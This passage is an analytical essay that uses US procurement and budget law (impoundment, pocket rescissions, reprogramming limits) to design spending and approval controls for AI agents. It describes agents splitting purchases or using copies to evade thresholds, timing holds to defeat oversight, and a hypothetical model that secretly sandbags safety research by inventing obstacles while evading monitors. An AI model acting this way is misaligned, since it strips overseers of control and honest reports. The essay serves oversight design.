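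Carril's *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2021) examined US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Below a threshold, officials could use a simplified procedure with fewer rules and more discretion. The threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal 2011, so Carril could estimate which contracts officials would have signed if it had stayed the same. Contracts bunched strongly just below the threshold. Several pieces of evidence indicated that officials were buying less, rather than splitting large contracts into small ones. They also gave up some purchases altogether. The higher threshold led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth $546 million.

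Carril also found that contracts under the stricter rules did worse on every measure, including delays, cost overruns and terminations. Larger contracts may be harder to carry out, but Carril argues that such differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Researchers disagree about whether officials' discretion does harm. Palguta and Pertold treat the Czech bunching as manipulation, made possible by a policy that let officials avoid open competition. Carril concludes that the American rules cost more than the waste they prevented. In Italy, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found that when officials kept public works contracts below a threshold, fewer firms bid. The effects on the discounts firms offered were mixed, and those on other outcomes were positive. The bunching came from administrations led by appointed officials, not elected ones.

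Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measures. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, found that a wider set of bidders for US defense contracts lowered the initial price but led to more cost overruns and delays. A researcher would therefore favor strict rules after looking only at bidding, but discretion after looking only at delivery.

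American and Hungarian officials may also differ in how often they share the government's goals. Carril estimates that officials who share those goals handle more than 82 percent of the transactions, and that the strict procedure costs an average of $12,800 per contract. On these figures, the best threshold for the government would be $345,000, but it would be lower if fewer officials shared its goals. The American result is therefore a poor guide to Hungary, and a worse guide to an AI agent if nobody has measured its aims.

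Weighing waste against the cost of review in the same way gives a rough threshold for an agent. Suppose a review costs *c* in time and delay, a share *p* of moves are bad, a bad move loses its whole value, and the reviewer catches a share *q* of bad moves. Reviewing a move of size *x* is worthwhile if *pqx* is greater than *c*, so the threshold should be *c*/(*pq*). If a review costs $10, one move in 50 is bad, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of bad moves, the threshold is about $830. If only one move in 100 is bad, it is about $1,670. The calculation assumes that the threshold doesn't change the agent's behavior, and the procurement studies give good reason to doubt that assumption.

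### Asking for less and dividing a move

Suppose the speech agent must ask before any purchase above $1,000, and approval takes a day, which costs the project $150 in lost progress. Without this rule, the agent would buy $1,200 of recordings. The last $200 worth would bring the project $260 of benefit, a net gain of $60. Asking would cost more than that, so the agent buys $1,000 of recordings without asking.

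The agent has done nothing wrong, since the manager wanted to control spending above $1,000 and there was none. But the project is $60 worse off than if the agent had bought what it needed, and the manager never finds out. Carril found much the same among American officials. The remedy is faster approval or a higher threshold.

Suppose the agent wants recordings for $5,000 and makes five purchases of $1,000. The project gets everything the agent wanted, but the manager has lost the chance to review a purchase five times the limit. The manager needs the limit to apply to a running total, which would stop the agent at the second purchase. A higher threshold would only let the agent spend more per purchase.

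A single purchase of $1,000 looks the same whether it stands alone or is part of a larger purchase split to stay below the limit. To tell the difference, the manager has to look at the agent's other purchases, particularly whether they came from the same seller, served the same purpose and were made close together. Even then, the agent's motive may be unclear, because AI agents normally break work into small steps, and buying a first batch of recordings to check their quality is good practice. If the limit applies to the running total of purchases, the manager doesn't need to determine the motive.

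A large move can also be spread over many sources. In the early 2000s the Pentagon reportedly paid for wartime priorities by cutting many smaller programs, each by less than the threshold. The procurement limit was then $20 million, so a $15 million program could have lost nearly all its money without Congress's approval. In fiscal 2005 Congress added the 20 percent limit, which capped that loss at $3 million. This protects each small program but doesn't limit what the department can collect from all of them combined. If 50 such programs each lost $3 million, the department would still have $150 million to spend elsewhere.

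A principal who wants to prevent this needs a total for the whole budget as well as one for each line. Congress similarly limited total transfers between accounts under the department's two main transfer authorities to $6 billion in fiscal 2020. In the speech project, the manager could limit how much the agent takes from any one experiment, how much any one team receives, and how much leaves the project in total.

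### Running totals shared across copies

An AI agent can divide a move among copies of itself as well as over time. If ten copies may each spend $1,000 without asking, they can spend $10,000 between them while each stays within its limit.

Ordinary permission-checking software would not detect a move split to stay below a threshold. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains that such software checks each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. It also tends to identify only the most recent requester, even if a person delegated the task to one agent, which passed part of it to another. Tallam proposes a system that records what has happened in the session and the whole chain of delegation, and prevents any agent from having more authority than whoever delegated to it.

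That condition is not enough for spending. An agent that may spend $1,000 can give each of ten helpers the right to spend $1,000, and no helper has more authority than the agent itself. The total has to belong to the original task, and every copy has to draw on it. A shared record, or ledger, could work as follows:

1. The manager's software gives the task one ledger, and every copy or helper that works on the task has to use it.
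2. Before a copy spends money, it asks the ledger to reserve the amount.
3. The ledger compares the new total with the limit and records the reservation in a single operation.
4. If the total would exceed the limit, the ledger refuses and sends the request to the manager.
5. After the purchase, the ledger records the actual price and releases any money left over.

The third step must be a single operation because copies can act at the same time. Suppose the task has used $900 of its $1,000 and ten copies each want to spend $100. If they all check the total before any of them records a purchase, each sees $100 left and spends it, bringing the total to $1,900.

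The ledger also needs a starting point. If it resets at midnight, the agent can spend $1,000 just before and another $1,000 just after. If it resets with each session, the agent can get a new allowance by starting a new one. For a two-week project, the simplest choice is to count from the first day, as Congress counts from the year's baseline. An agent that runs indefinitely could have a limit on its total spending over any 30-day period.

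With a shared total, once the first few copies have used up the allowance, all the others must ask before spending even $5, and the manager again has to read many trivial requests. The manager could divide the allowance among the copies in advance, but some would then run out while others had money left. It may be better for the manager to review the purchases as a group each time the total reaches the $1,000 limit and, if they look sensible, restart the count.

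### Approval tied to effects

A running total is useful only if it counts the right thing. If the manager tells the speech agent to ask before it lends more than 20 processors, the agent could lend 20 processors for 20 hours instead of 40 for ten, and the translation team would get the same 400 processor-hours without the agent having to ask. The agent could also run the translation team's experiment as one of the speech project's own jobs, which would take just as much computing time from the speech project without counting as a loan.

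Both gaps close if the rule is based on the effect, so that the agent must ask before more than 200 of the project's processor-hours go to other teams' work, by whatever means. Congress similarly requires notice of any reprogramming that "creates or eliminates" a program, whatever the agency calls the change. The rule for the speech agent should also cover processors that the agent deliberately leaves idle, since the project loses those hours too.

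Harm may also come from a combination of steps, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of the raw invoices. Because Tallam's system tracks the session, it can stop an agent that has read confidential material from sending a message outside the company, even if the agent normally has permission to send one.

An approval can describe an effect too, rather than a command. If the manager agrees that the translation team may have 400 processor-hours by Friday, the agent can provide them in whatever way suits the cluster, without asking about each job. Every job counts toward the 400 hours, and the agent needs a new approval to exceed that total. If the manager had approved only a command to start a job, the agent might have used it for something else.

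Effects are harder to check than names, because a cluster can easily recognize a command and count processor-hours but may not be able to determine whose work a job serves. The agent's own label is weak evidence, because the agent chose it. The cluster's records of which data a job reads and where it saves the results are better evidence, but they may not show which team the job serves if the speech and translation teams share data or are training a model together.

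Besides allowing or refusing a request, Tallam's system can narrow it, change it, or delay it until a condition is met. In a doubtful case, such as a job that might be for the translation team, the cluster could let the job start on 20 processors, count its hours toward the limit, and ask the manager about the other 20.

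## What happens when the principal does not answer

If a cluster holds back 20 processors until the manager replies, it also needs a rule for what happens when no reply comes. Under a 1974 law, a President who wants to cancel money that Congress has appropriated must ask Congress, and must release the money if Congress doesn't answer. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Trump administration cancelled spending without an answer by asking so late that the money would expire while Congress still had time to reply.

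These disputes concern withholding, which counts as reallocation even when the money is not moved elsewhere. GAO's web guide *Impoundment Control Act* defines an impoundment as any delay or withholding of funding by the executive branch "through action or inaction". An official who never invites applications for a grant may therefore impound the money, just as one who orders a freeze does.

### The Nixon dispute and the 1974 Act

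In 1972 Congress overrode President Nixon's veto of a clean-water law that provided up to $11 billion over two years for sewage works. Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency to allot no more than $5 billion of it. New York City sued, and in *Train v. City of New York* (1975) the Supreme Court ruled that the law gave the executive no power to hold back the rest.

Justice Elena Kagan notes in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025) that Congress counted more than 60 lawsuits over Nixon's impoundments. Courts consistently rejected Nixon's claim that the Constitution let him impound money. He also often lost on whether a particular law required him to spend the money or gave him some choice. But lawsuits were slow, and Nixon had left office by the time the Supreme Court ruled on the sewage works. The Impoundment Control Act of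 1974 created two quicker procedures, one for canceling spending and one for delaying it.

Canceling appropriated money is called rescission. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), a two-part paper, explains the procedure:

1. The President sends both chambers a special message proposing the cancellation.
2. The administration may withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session. Days on which either chamber has adjourned for more than three days don't count.
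3. Congress may pass a bill that cancels all or part of the money. The Act limits debate in the Senate, so the bill needs only a simple majority there and not the usual 60 votes.
4. If Congress hasn't passed a bill by the end of the 45 days, the President must let agencies use the money, and may not propose canceling it again.

Without the ban on asking again, a President could send the same proposal every 45 days and withhold the money all year. An AI agent, which can ask with little effort, could likewise repeat a request until the manager was too tired or busy to consider it carefully.

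The President and Congress can still agree under this default. In May 2025 President Trump proposed canceling $9.4 billion, and in July Congress canceled $9 billion of it. That was the procedure's first success since 1992, although Presidents had proposed more than 1,200 rescissions by 2020.

Congress had considered the opposite default. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* (2018), a legal opinion for the House Budget Committee, describes a 1973 bill that would have let an impoundment stand unless one chamber disapproved it within 60 days. Congress did not adopt this rule for cancellations but adopted a similar one for delays.

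### How the power to defer fell with the veto

Under the 1974 Act, the President could defer, or delay, spending until the end of the fiscal year at the latest, and the deferral stood unless one chamber voted against it. It made some sense to let a deferral stand when Congress did not respond, because a delay usually does less harm than a cancellation and either chamber could end it by simple majority.

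The arrangement depended on Congress learning of a delay soon enough to respond. GAO's *Review of the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after 2 Years* (1977) found that Presidents had generally complied with the Act but had failed to report some impoundments and had reported others so late as to frustrate the Act's purpose.

The Supreme Court's 1983 *Chadha* ruling meant that a single chamber of Congress could no longer veto a deferral. If the rest of the provision survived, the President could delay spending for any reason, and Congress would have to pass a law to stop him. In 1986 the Reagan administration deferred money for housing and community development, and the city of New Haven and other parties sued.

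The government argued that only the veto was invalid. In *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987), a federal appeals court disagreed, concluding that Congress would not have given the President the power to defer spending without the veto, so both were invalid. Congress amended the Act later that year. A President now may not defer money because of disagreement with a program. Deferrals are allowed only to provide for contingencies, to achieve savings made possible by changed requirements or greater efficiency, or as another law specifically provides.

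The appeals court's reasoning also applies to software agents. Suppose the manager lets the speech agent lend processors after a day's notice because the manager can veto any loan. If the messaging system breaks down, the agent should lose its permission to lend without a reply until the system is repaired. Otherwise, the agent could keep lending processors when the manager has no way to veto the loans.

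### The line-item veto

With the Line Item Veto Act of 1996, Congress reversed the default for cancellations. After signing a law, the President had five days to cancel particular items of spending and certain tax benefits. A cancellation took effect when Congress received the President's message. It stood unless Congress restored the item by passing a new law, which the President could veto.

President Clinton canceled 82 items in 1997, and Congress overrode him on 38 military construction projects. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down the Line Item Veto Act because it let the President in effect repeal part of a law without Congress passing a new one.

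| Procedure | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to change that result |
|---|---|---|
| Rescission under the 1974 Act | The President must release the money | Both chambers pass a bill canceling it |
| Deferral before *Chadha* | The delay continues | One chamber votes against it |
| Cancellation under the 1996 Act | The money is gone | Both chambers pass a bill restoring it, by two thirds if the President vetoes it |

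The default when Congress doesn't act determined how much support the President needed. To rescind money under the 1974 Act, he needs a majority in both chambers. Under the 1996 Act, a cancellation stood without any support if Congress didn't vote. If Congress passed a bill to disapprove it, he could veto the bill and keep the cancellation with the support of 34 senators, because an override takes 67 if all 100 vote.

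### Asking too late for an answer

In a pocket rescission, the President proposes to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before the 45 days are over. Most appropriations that expire do so on September 30, so a proposal sent after about August 16 leaves fewer than 45 days. The President must still release the money when the period ends, but by then agencies can use it only to pay bills they had already incurred, not to make new commitments.

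The method doesn't work for money that never expires. It also doesn't work for money that another law requires the government to pay out, such as grants that states receive under a fixed formula, because the Act doesn't let the President withhold it.

On August 28, 2025, President Trump proposed canceling $4.9 billion of foreign aid from 15 accounts, all due to expire on September 30. The House received the proposal that day, but the Senate did not receive it until September 8, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Pocket Rescissions and the Power of the Purse* (2025). The 45 days therefore ran until October 23, more than three weeks after the money would expire. The administration could withhold the money during the 45 days, so the late delivery helped it.

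Aid groups had already sued over the withholding of foreign aid. On September 3, a federal judge ordered the government to commit about $10.5 billion before the deadline, including $4 billion that the special message covered. The Supreme Court suspended the order for that $4 billion on September 26, four days before the money expired.

The Court gave three reasons. First, the government had made a sufficient showing that the 1974 Act barred this kind of lawsuit by private groups. Second, it had made a sufficient showing that the groups could not get mandamus, a direct court order to officials. Third, the harm to the President's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. The Court called this a preliminary view and did not decide whether a President may withhold money until the money expires.

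Kagan, joined by two other justices, argued that the Act could not bar the lawsuit because its first section says that nothing in it affects the claims of "any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". She also pointed out that a month earlier the government had told a lower court that private groups could sue to enforce appropriations. Although the ruling was legally temporary, its effect was permanent because the money would never reach the people Congress had meant it for.

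The administration did the same thing a year later, with even less time left. On Friday, September 25, 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year, it proposed canceling $810 million from 11 accounts. *Trump's $810 Million in Funding Cuts Are Unconstitutional* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the largest part, $567 million, was for refugee resettlement. The House was in recess until after the November elections, and OMB withheld the money at once.

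GAO replied on September 29 with decision B-338788, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), concluding that the President could not withhold the money beyond the end of the fiscal year. It took no position on the programs. OMB's director, Russell Vought, dismissed the decision and called GAO "hyper partisan", according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, was among those who condemned the cancellation.

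Several lawsuits followed within days. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026) reports that a group of states including California sued over the cancellation, and that an association whose members run education programs for migrant families sued over $24.9 million. The National Urban League and local housing groups sued over $56 million for housing counseling. On the last day of the fiscal year, Judge Jia Cobb temporarily delayed the expiry of that $56 million, according to *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump's funding cancellation* (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, 2026). The order preserved the money while the court considered the case, the opposite of what the Supreme Court's order did in 2025.

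The 2026 lawsuits concern domestic spending, so the argument about foreign affairs should carry little weight in them, but the argument about who may sue applies as much as before. In *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* (October 7), the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the cancellations, did not expect the courts to resolve the matter quickly and urged Congress itself to restore the money. It noted that no court had yet upheld a pocket rescission on the merits.

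### Two readings of the same silence

The administration's legal case comes from the Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to GAO on Rescissions* (2018), written during Trump's first term. OMB points out that the Act's section on deferrals forbids a delay past the end of the fiscal year, while its section on rescissions has no such limit, and that the Act says the rules for deferrals don't apply to rescissions. OMB infers that Congress considered the end of the year and chose to restrict only deferrals.

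Its second argument relies on GAO's 1975 statement to Congress that the 45-day wait was "a major deficiency" in the Act, because Congress had been unable to reject two proposals before the money lapsed. GAO asked Congress to change the law, which suggests that GAO then thought the law allowed the money to lapse this way.

OMB also relies on precedent. From 1974 to 2000, Presidents sent 19 rescission messages between June and August. Money lapsed under Presidents Ford and Carter while Congress was still considering their proposals, and GAO recorded this without objecting. OMB also argues that the words "shall be available" in an ordinary appropriation don't create a separate legal duty to spend. If they did, the President could withhold money under the Act only if he already had that discretion.

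The administration rejects the objection that a pocket rescission repeals a law, arguing that the money lapses by operation of law on a date Congress chose.

Under the Act, money proposed for rescission "shall be made available for obligation unless" Congress passes a bill to cancel it. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay. GAO reads "shall" as a command and the "unless" clause as its only exception. Money can't be used for new commitments after it expires, so GAO concludes that the President must release it before then, even if the 45 days are not over. He must also release it early enough for the agency to spend it prudently, which may take anywhere from hours to months, depending on the program.

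GAO adds that the power to withhold money comes with the duty to release it. It quotes Senator Sam Ervin, the sponsor of a related bill, who told the Senate in 1974 that the President's recommendation by itself "would have no legal effect whatsoever". It also compares the pocket rescission with the line-item veto. If the President can let money expire by timing a message, Congress has to pass a law to save money it has already appropriated. Congress rejected that default in 1974, and GAO argues that the Constitution doesn't let a President shorten the life of an appropriation by himself.

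The 1975 report is the evidence most awkward for GAO. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?*, a blog post from August 2025, says that the agency's position has evolved with new Supreme Court rulings and amendments to the Act. The explanation is fair, but in giving it GAO concedes that the text did not always seem so clear.

The precedents help OMB less than they first appear to:

| Message | Amount | Days until the money expired |
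|---|---|---|
| Ford, July 25, 1975 | $10 million | 67 |
| Carter, July 19, 1977 | $21 million | 73 |
| Trump, August 28, 2025 | $4.9 billion | 33 |
| Trump, September 25, 2026 | $810 million | 5 |

Ford and Carter each gave Congress more than 45 calendar days. The money lapsed because Congress's August recess stopped the count of session days while the withholding continued. Congress later passed a bill approving Carter's cancellation. A 1974 case is unclear because the withholding began before the Act existed. These episodes show that the Act had a gap, but not that a President may create one on purpose. OMB could reply that the President's motive is irrelevant if the withholding is lawful.

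The judge in the 2025 case read the Act in a third way. According to the second part of the Congressional Research Service's paper, he appeared to find that the President cannot withhold money, even in the middle of the year, unless Congress votes to cancel it. This reading would remove the timing problem, but it contradicts both GAO's and OMB's, and Presidents of both parties have withheld money while Congress considered their proposals.

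GAO's reading seems better because it alone of the three lets the President withhold money temporarily while preserving Congress's default. Under OMB's reading, Congress's answer hardly matters late in the year. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the administration has claimed that a pocket rescission would stand even if Congress voted against it. But GAO has to infer the deadline for releasing the money from other words in the Act, and there would be little dispute if Congress had written that deadline down.

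### Defaults and deadlines for an AI agent

A company can write such deadlines into its software before it hands over any resources. It should first settle that silence leaves an AI agent with the same powers it had before it asked. This rule is compatible with advance notice. If the manager has agreed that the speech agent may lend up to 20 processors on a day's notice, the agent already has that power and can go ahead if the manager doesn't reply within the day. If the agent asks to lend 40, it should treat silence as a refusal.

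The agent should also change as little as possible while it waits. The 1974 Act lets the President withhold the money during the 45 days, so he gets part of what he wants as soon as he asks. That does little harm in March, but in September the hold can last until the money expires. Whether a temporary hold is safe depends on how much time remains, so the agent shouldn't be free to choose when to start one.

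Let *T* be the moment a resource expires, *L* the time needed to put it to use, and *R* the time the principal has to answer. An agent may hold the resource while it waits only if it asks by

*T* − *L* − *R*.

If money expires on September 30, an answer can take 45 days, and no time is needed to spend the money, the last day to start a hold is August 16. If the agency needs 30 days to award grants, the last day is July 17. A company could enforce this deadline by having the software block any hold that starts later.

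Suppose the speech agent wants to cancel a $3,000 purchase of recordings that the manager ordered. The budget lapses at the end of day 14, the seller needs two days to complete a sale, and the manager has one day to answer. The agent can hold the purchase while it waits for an answer only if it asks by the end of day 11. If it asks a day later and still holds the purchase, the sale can't be completed before the budget lapses, whatever the manager answers.

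Under GAO's rule, the agent would then go ahead with the purchase unless the manager has already agreed to cancel it. This may waste $3,000 if the agent is right about the recordings. The simplest way to avoid the choice is to extend the deadline while the request is pending, much as Judge Cobb delayed the expiry of the housing money. A company can usually extend a deadline on its own budget, but not on a seller's offer that ends on Friday.

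The agent may also learn on day 12, for example, that the company already owns the recordings. A short list of permitted reasons for a late hold, like the list that has governed deferrals since 1987, would cover such cases. Duplicate recordings would qualify because stopping the purchase saves money without defeating its purpose, but the agent's opinion that the project is a poor idea would not.

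The late delivery to the Senate in 2025 shows that the starting point of a time limit also matters. If the agent has to wait before acting, the waiting period should begin when the manager receives the message, because otherwise the agent gains from slow delivery. If the agent is already withholding something, the limit on the hold should run from when the hold begins. The 1974 Act uses one count of days for both purposes. The count stops when Congress adjourns, which preserves Congress's time to answer but also lets the President withhold the money for longer. An AI agent could similarly prolong a hold by pausing a purchase on Friday evening if weekends didn't count.

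Some resources, such as computing power, are lost whenever they sit idle. If the agent holds 64 processors idle from Friday evening to Sunday evening while it waits for an answer, the company loses 3,072 processor-hours that no later decision can restore. For computing power, *L* hardly matters, because a hold does harm from the start. The agent should keep the processors on the work the manager assigned until the manager agrees to something else, unless that work is causing damage.

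The Congressional Research Service lists similar fixes for the 1974 Act. Congress could bar rescission messages late in the year, or require the President to release money in time for agencies to spend it. It could also have the government record the withheld money as committed, so that the money doesn't expire. The last option resembles a reservation in a company's ledger, which would keep the $3,000 in place until the manager decided.

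### Withholding effort

All these rules depend on the agent telling the principal that it is withholding something, and agencies sometimes don't. The Institute of Museum and Library Services, a small federal grant-making agency, sent Congress no special message about withheld money and did not answer GAO's questions. GAO still established from sworn testimony, court cases, public spending data and the agency's website that the agency had withheld grants in violation of the Act.

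An agency can also not try very hard to spend its money. Congress directed the State Department to spend $524 million on family planning, $165 million on nutrition and $109 million on neglected tropical diseases. Barry-Jester (2026) found in *A Huge Grab of Power*, a ProPublica investigation, that officials had made little or no effort to spend it. If nobody invites and reviews applications, the money will eventually lapse without any order to cancel it.

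An AI model could withhold effort in a similar way. Suppose a company uses one model both for research that makes AI more capable and for research that makes it safer. The model objects to some of the safety work, but instead of refusing, it gives up on approaches that work and cites obstacles that don't exist. On equally difficult coding tasks, it completes 16 percent of the graded items when the company calls the work capability research, but 10 percent when the company calls it safety research.

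In budget terms, this resembles a deferral for policy reasons made without sending a message to Congress. The company assigned the model's work to a purpose, and less of that work went to it. GAO's phrase "action or inaction" would cover this, since deliberately leaving a task half done withholds resources just as failing to award a grant does.

The comparison is weaker on measurement. Congress knows how much it appropriated, so anyone with the spending data can calculate how much went unspent. Nobody specifies how much effort a model should make. A company can measure how much text a model produces or how much computing time it uses, but a model that invents obstacles may score high on both. The fall from 16 to 10 percent measures results, so it doesn't mean the model reduced its effort by three eighths. The company can detect the shortfall only if it builds a baseline by giving the model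 the same kind of work under another description.

One manager would have little chance of noticing such a gap. With completion rates of 16 and 10 percent, a standard statistical test needs about 490 graded items under each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It needs more if several items belong to one task and tend to succeed or fail together. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the gap either. Transformer, a publication on AI, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors, so a monitor has less to read. Astra can also detect when it is being evaluated, and a model with that ability might try harder on matched tasks that it recognized as a test.

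Poor work can also be unintentional. GAO has long distinguished impoundment from delays that occur while an agency is genuinely trying to carry out a program. The same distinction applies to a model that finds a task hard, but an agency's emails and schedules are usually better evidence of intent than a model's account of its own work. Matched tasks help because they are about equally difficult, although the description might also change how the model understands the job.

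Hard caps don't help here either, because they only stop an agent from using too much, and the problem here is that it gives too little. Congress has the same difficulty with money, since the Treasury can refuse a payment that exceeds an appropriation but can't make an official sign a grant. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to a cap is a required result that somebody else can check, such as tests the software must pass. Research often has no such test, because a failed experiment may be a good result.

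Open refusal is less harmful than either kind of secret withholding. If an agent refuses a task and hands back its processors and budget, the manager can give the work to a person or another model, whereas nobody else can spend an appropriation that a President withholds. The refusal can therefore safely stand if the manager doesn't answer, since the agent has gained no power over the resources. Two of the earlier problems remain. An agent that refuses on the last day leaves no time to find a replacement, and if every available agent runs on the same model, they may all refuse. The agent should therefore have to raise its doubts when it receives the task, or as soon as they arise.

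Concealed underperformance also gives the principal misleading information for later decisions. If a model tests a safety method halfheartedly, its developers may conclude that the method doesn't work. If the speech agent had put little effort into its work, its results on the fourth day would have looked just as disappointing, and the manager would have had good reason to approve the loan.

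## Whether a duty to ask can be enforced

A duty to ask has little effect if the speech agent can lend 40 processors without asking and face no consequences. Three things can make an agent ask first. The law can make an unapproved move invalid or punishable. The prospect of a later sanction can work if the principal is likely to find out and trust the agent with less next time. A physical or technical barrier, such as a locked safe or a cluster that rejects unapproved jobs, can block the move until approval arrives.

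Congress relies almost entirely on agencies' fear of sanctions to enforce its approval rules. The Supreme Court weakened the legal basis for those rules in 1983, and little prevents an agency from moving money without approval, because the officials who release federal money work for the President.

### Why committee approval is legally weak

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he had good character and would suffer extreme hardship. The law let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision by its own vote, and the House did so for Chadha and five others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), Congress had by then written this kind of power, called a legislative veto, into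 hundreds of laws.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the one-house legislative veto. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a bill and present it to the President, who can sign or veto it. The House's vote had changed Chadha's legal rights, since without it he could have stayed in the United States. The Court therefore treated the vote as lawmaking that had bypassed the Senate and the President. Two weeks later, it applied the ruling to a veto that required both chambers, which also bypassed the President.

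A law that requires a committee's approval is even harder to defend, because a committee is only part of one chamber. In 1991 the Court also rejected a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports. The Congressional Research Service considers it likely that committee approval requirements violate *Chadha*. Congress keeps enacting them anyway. By one survey's count, it enacted nearly 1,000 new legislative vetoes between *Chadha* and the end of 2013.

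Requiring advance notice has a much stronger legal basis. Congress may require an agency to report a planned action and then wait, for example, 45 days, and the *Chadha* opinion cited such rules with approval. Breaking a notice rule can also violate the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from spending money that Congress has not made available. GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* for fiscal 2025 include a case in which the Department of Labor admitted breaking the Act by spending $498,095 without advance notice to Congress. Even though the rule was binding, the department did not report the September 2017 violation until October 2024.

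One form of committee approval is probably also constitutional. GAO gives the example of a law that requires committees to approve a large public building project before Congress may appropriate money for it. The agency has no right to spend on the building yet, so the committees take nothing away from it. But a committee that blocks the use of money already appropriated interferes with a power the agency has. A company faces no such constitutional limit, but the same design is useful there. The manager can withhold access to the extra processors until approving a loan, instead of granting access and telling the agent to ask before using it.

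The Pentagon's approval rule for large reprogrammings is weaker than a committee veto in a statute, because it appears only in the statement that accompanies the spending law and in the department's own regulations. According to McGarry, the Supreme Court and GAO both hold that such statements do not bind agencies by themselves. If Congress put the rule into the law, *Chadha* would probably make it unenforceable. A Pentagon spokesman said in 2019 that the department seeks approval "as a matter of comity", meaning courtesy between branches of government.

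### NASA's informal promise

An agency with something to lose may ask for approval even when the law can't force it to. On July 18, 1984, President Reagan signed a spending law with seven provisions that required committee approval for certain uses of the money. In his signing statement (Reagan Library, 1984), he called the provisions unconstitutional and said the government would implement such laws consistently with *Chadha*. In practice, an agency could notify the committees and then act without their approval.

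Some of the provisions concerned NASA, which could exceed spending ceilings on particular programs if the Appropriations Committees agreed. The House committee responded that it would repeal both the approval requirement and NASA's authority to exceed the ceilings. NASA would then have needed a new law each time a program had to exceed its ceiling.

NASA's administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the committees on August 9 to propose an alternative. Congress would take both the ceilings and the approval requirement out of the law and put the ceilings in the report explaining it. In return, NASA would promise not to exceed them without the committees' approval. Nobody could enforce the promise in court, but NASA was still keeping it in 1993, knowing that the committees could put the ceilings back into law.

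Congress carried out a similar threat a few years later. In 1987, OMB director James Miller objected to a rule that required written approval for transfers of foreign aid. The House committee threatened to remove both the rule and the authority to transfer, and OMB backed down. When Miller objected again the next year, Congress removed both. In 1989 the two sides agreed that the administration would notify the committees and wait 15 days. The administration could still proceed over an objection, but would probably lose the transfer authority the following year.

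Louis Fisher, a scholar of the separation of powers, regards these arrangements as sensible bargains. In *Obama's Objections to Committee Veto Misguided* (2012), he traces them to the 1940s, when agencies gained more freedom to shift money in return for notifying committees and sometimes getting their approval. He argues that the process worked well before *Chadha* and kept working after it. Presidents can denounce committee approval in principle, but an agency has to return to the same committees every year.

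Bagenstos (2026), in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, sees the same incentive behind much of federal spending law. Lawyers and budget officers in the executive branch hold agencies to what Congress expected, because Congress could otherwise cut the agencies' funds or attach new restrictions the next year. Courts have little need to intervene as long as that threat is effective.

### The border-barrier transfers

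In 2019 President Trump wanted more money for barriers on the Mexican border than Congress had provided. The Pentagon transferred $1 billion in March and $1.5 billion in May to an account for fighting drug trafficking, which it could use to build barriers for the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2020 it moved another $3.8 billion. It did not ask the defense committees to approve any of this $6.3 billion. (A further $3.6 billion came from military construction under emergency powers, for which the department's rules required no such request.)

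McGarry concludes that the $6.3 billion in transfers met the department's own criteria for requiring prior approval, because they exceeded the thresholds and used its general authority to move money between accounts. The department labeled them simply "reprogramming actions", a category it had not used for completed moves since at least 1999. In March 2019 two House committee chairmen wrote letters "denying" the first transfer, though the department had not requested their approval. The department went ahead with that transfer and also made the one in May.

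The House then passed bills to prohibit such transfers and to cut the department's main transfer authority from $6 billion to $1.5 billion. A former Pentagon comptroller, Robert Hale, warned that restricting the authority would "significantly harm" the department's ability to manage its money. In the end, congressional leaders and the White House agreed to leave the authority alone as part of a deal on unrelated spending limits. Congress lowered only some of the thresholds for prior approval:

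| Type of money | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | $10 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Operations | $15 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Procurement | $20 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Research | $10 million | $10 million | $15 million |

*The 20 percent limit on procurement and research lines did not change.*

The lower thresholds took effect in December 2019. Less than two months later, the department made its largest border transfer, again without asking. Lower thresholds were a poor sanction for not asking, because they only required the department to ask more often, and it had just shown that it could simply not ask. The burden fell mainly on managers of ordinary programs, who had no part in the decision. By fiscal 2026, only the procurement threshold was still below its 2019 level.

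Binding limits worked better. The law set the $6 billion total, and the 2020 border transfer used 63 percent of it, leaving less for the department's other needs. When Congress gave the department $10.5 billion for the coronavirus pandemic in March 2020, it allowed transfers to other accounts but excluded the counter-drug account, so this money could not reach the border by that route. Congress did not try to close every route, and the department can still shift large sums. GAO's *DOD Used Multiple Strategies to Fund Operations* (2026) lists $1.74 billion that the department realigned and $608 million that it transferred for border operations from the start of fiscal 2025 into fiscal 2026.

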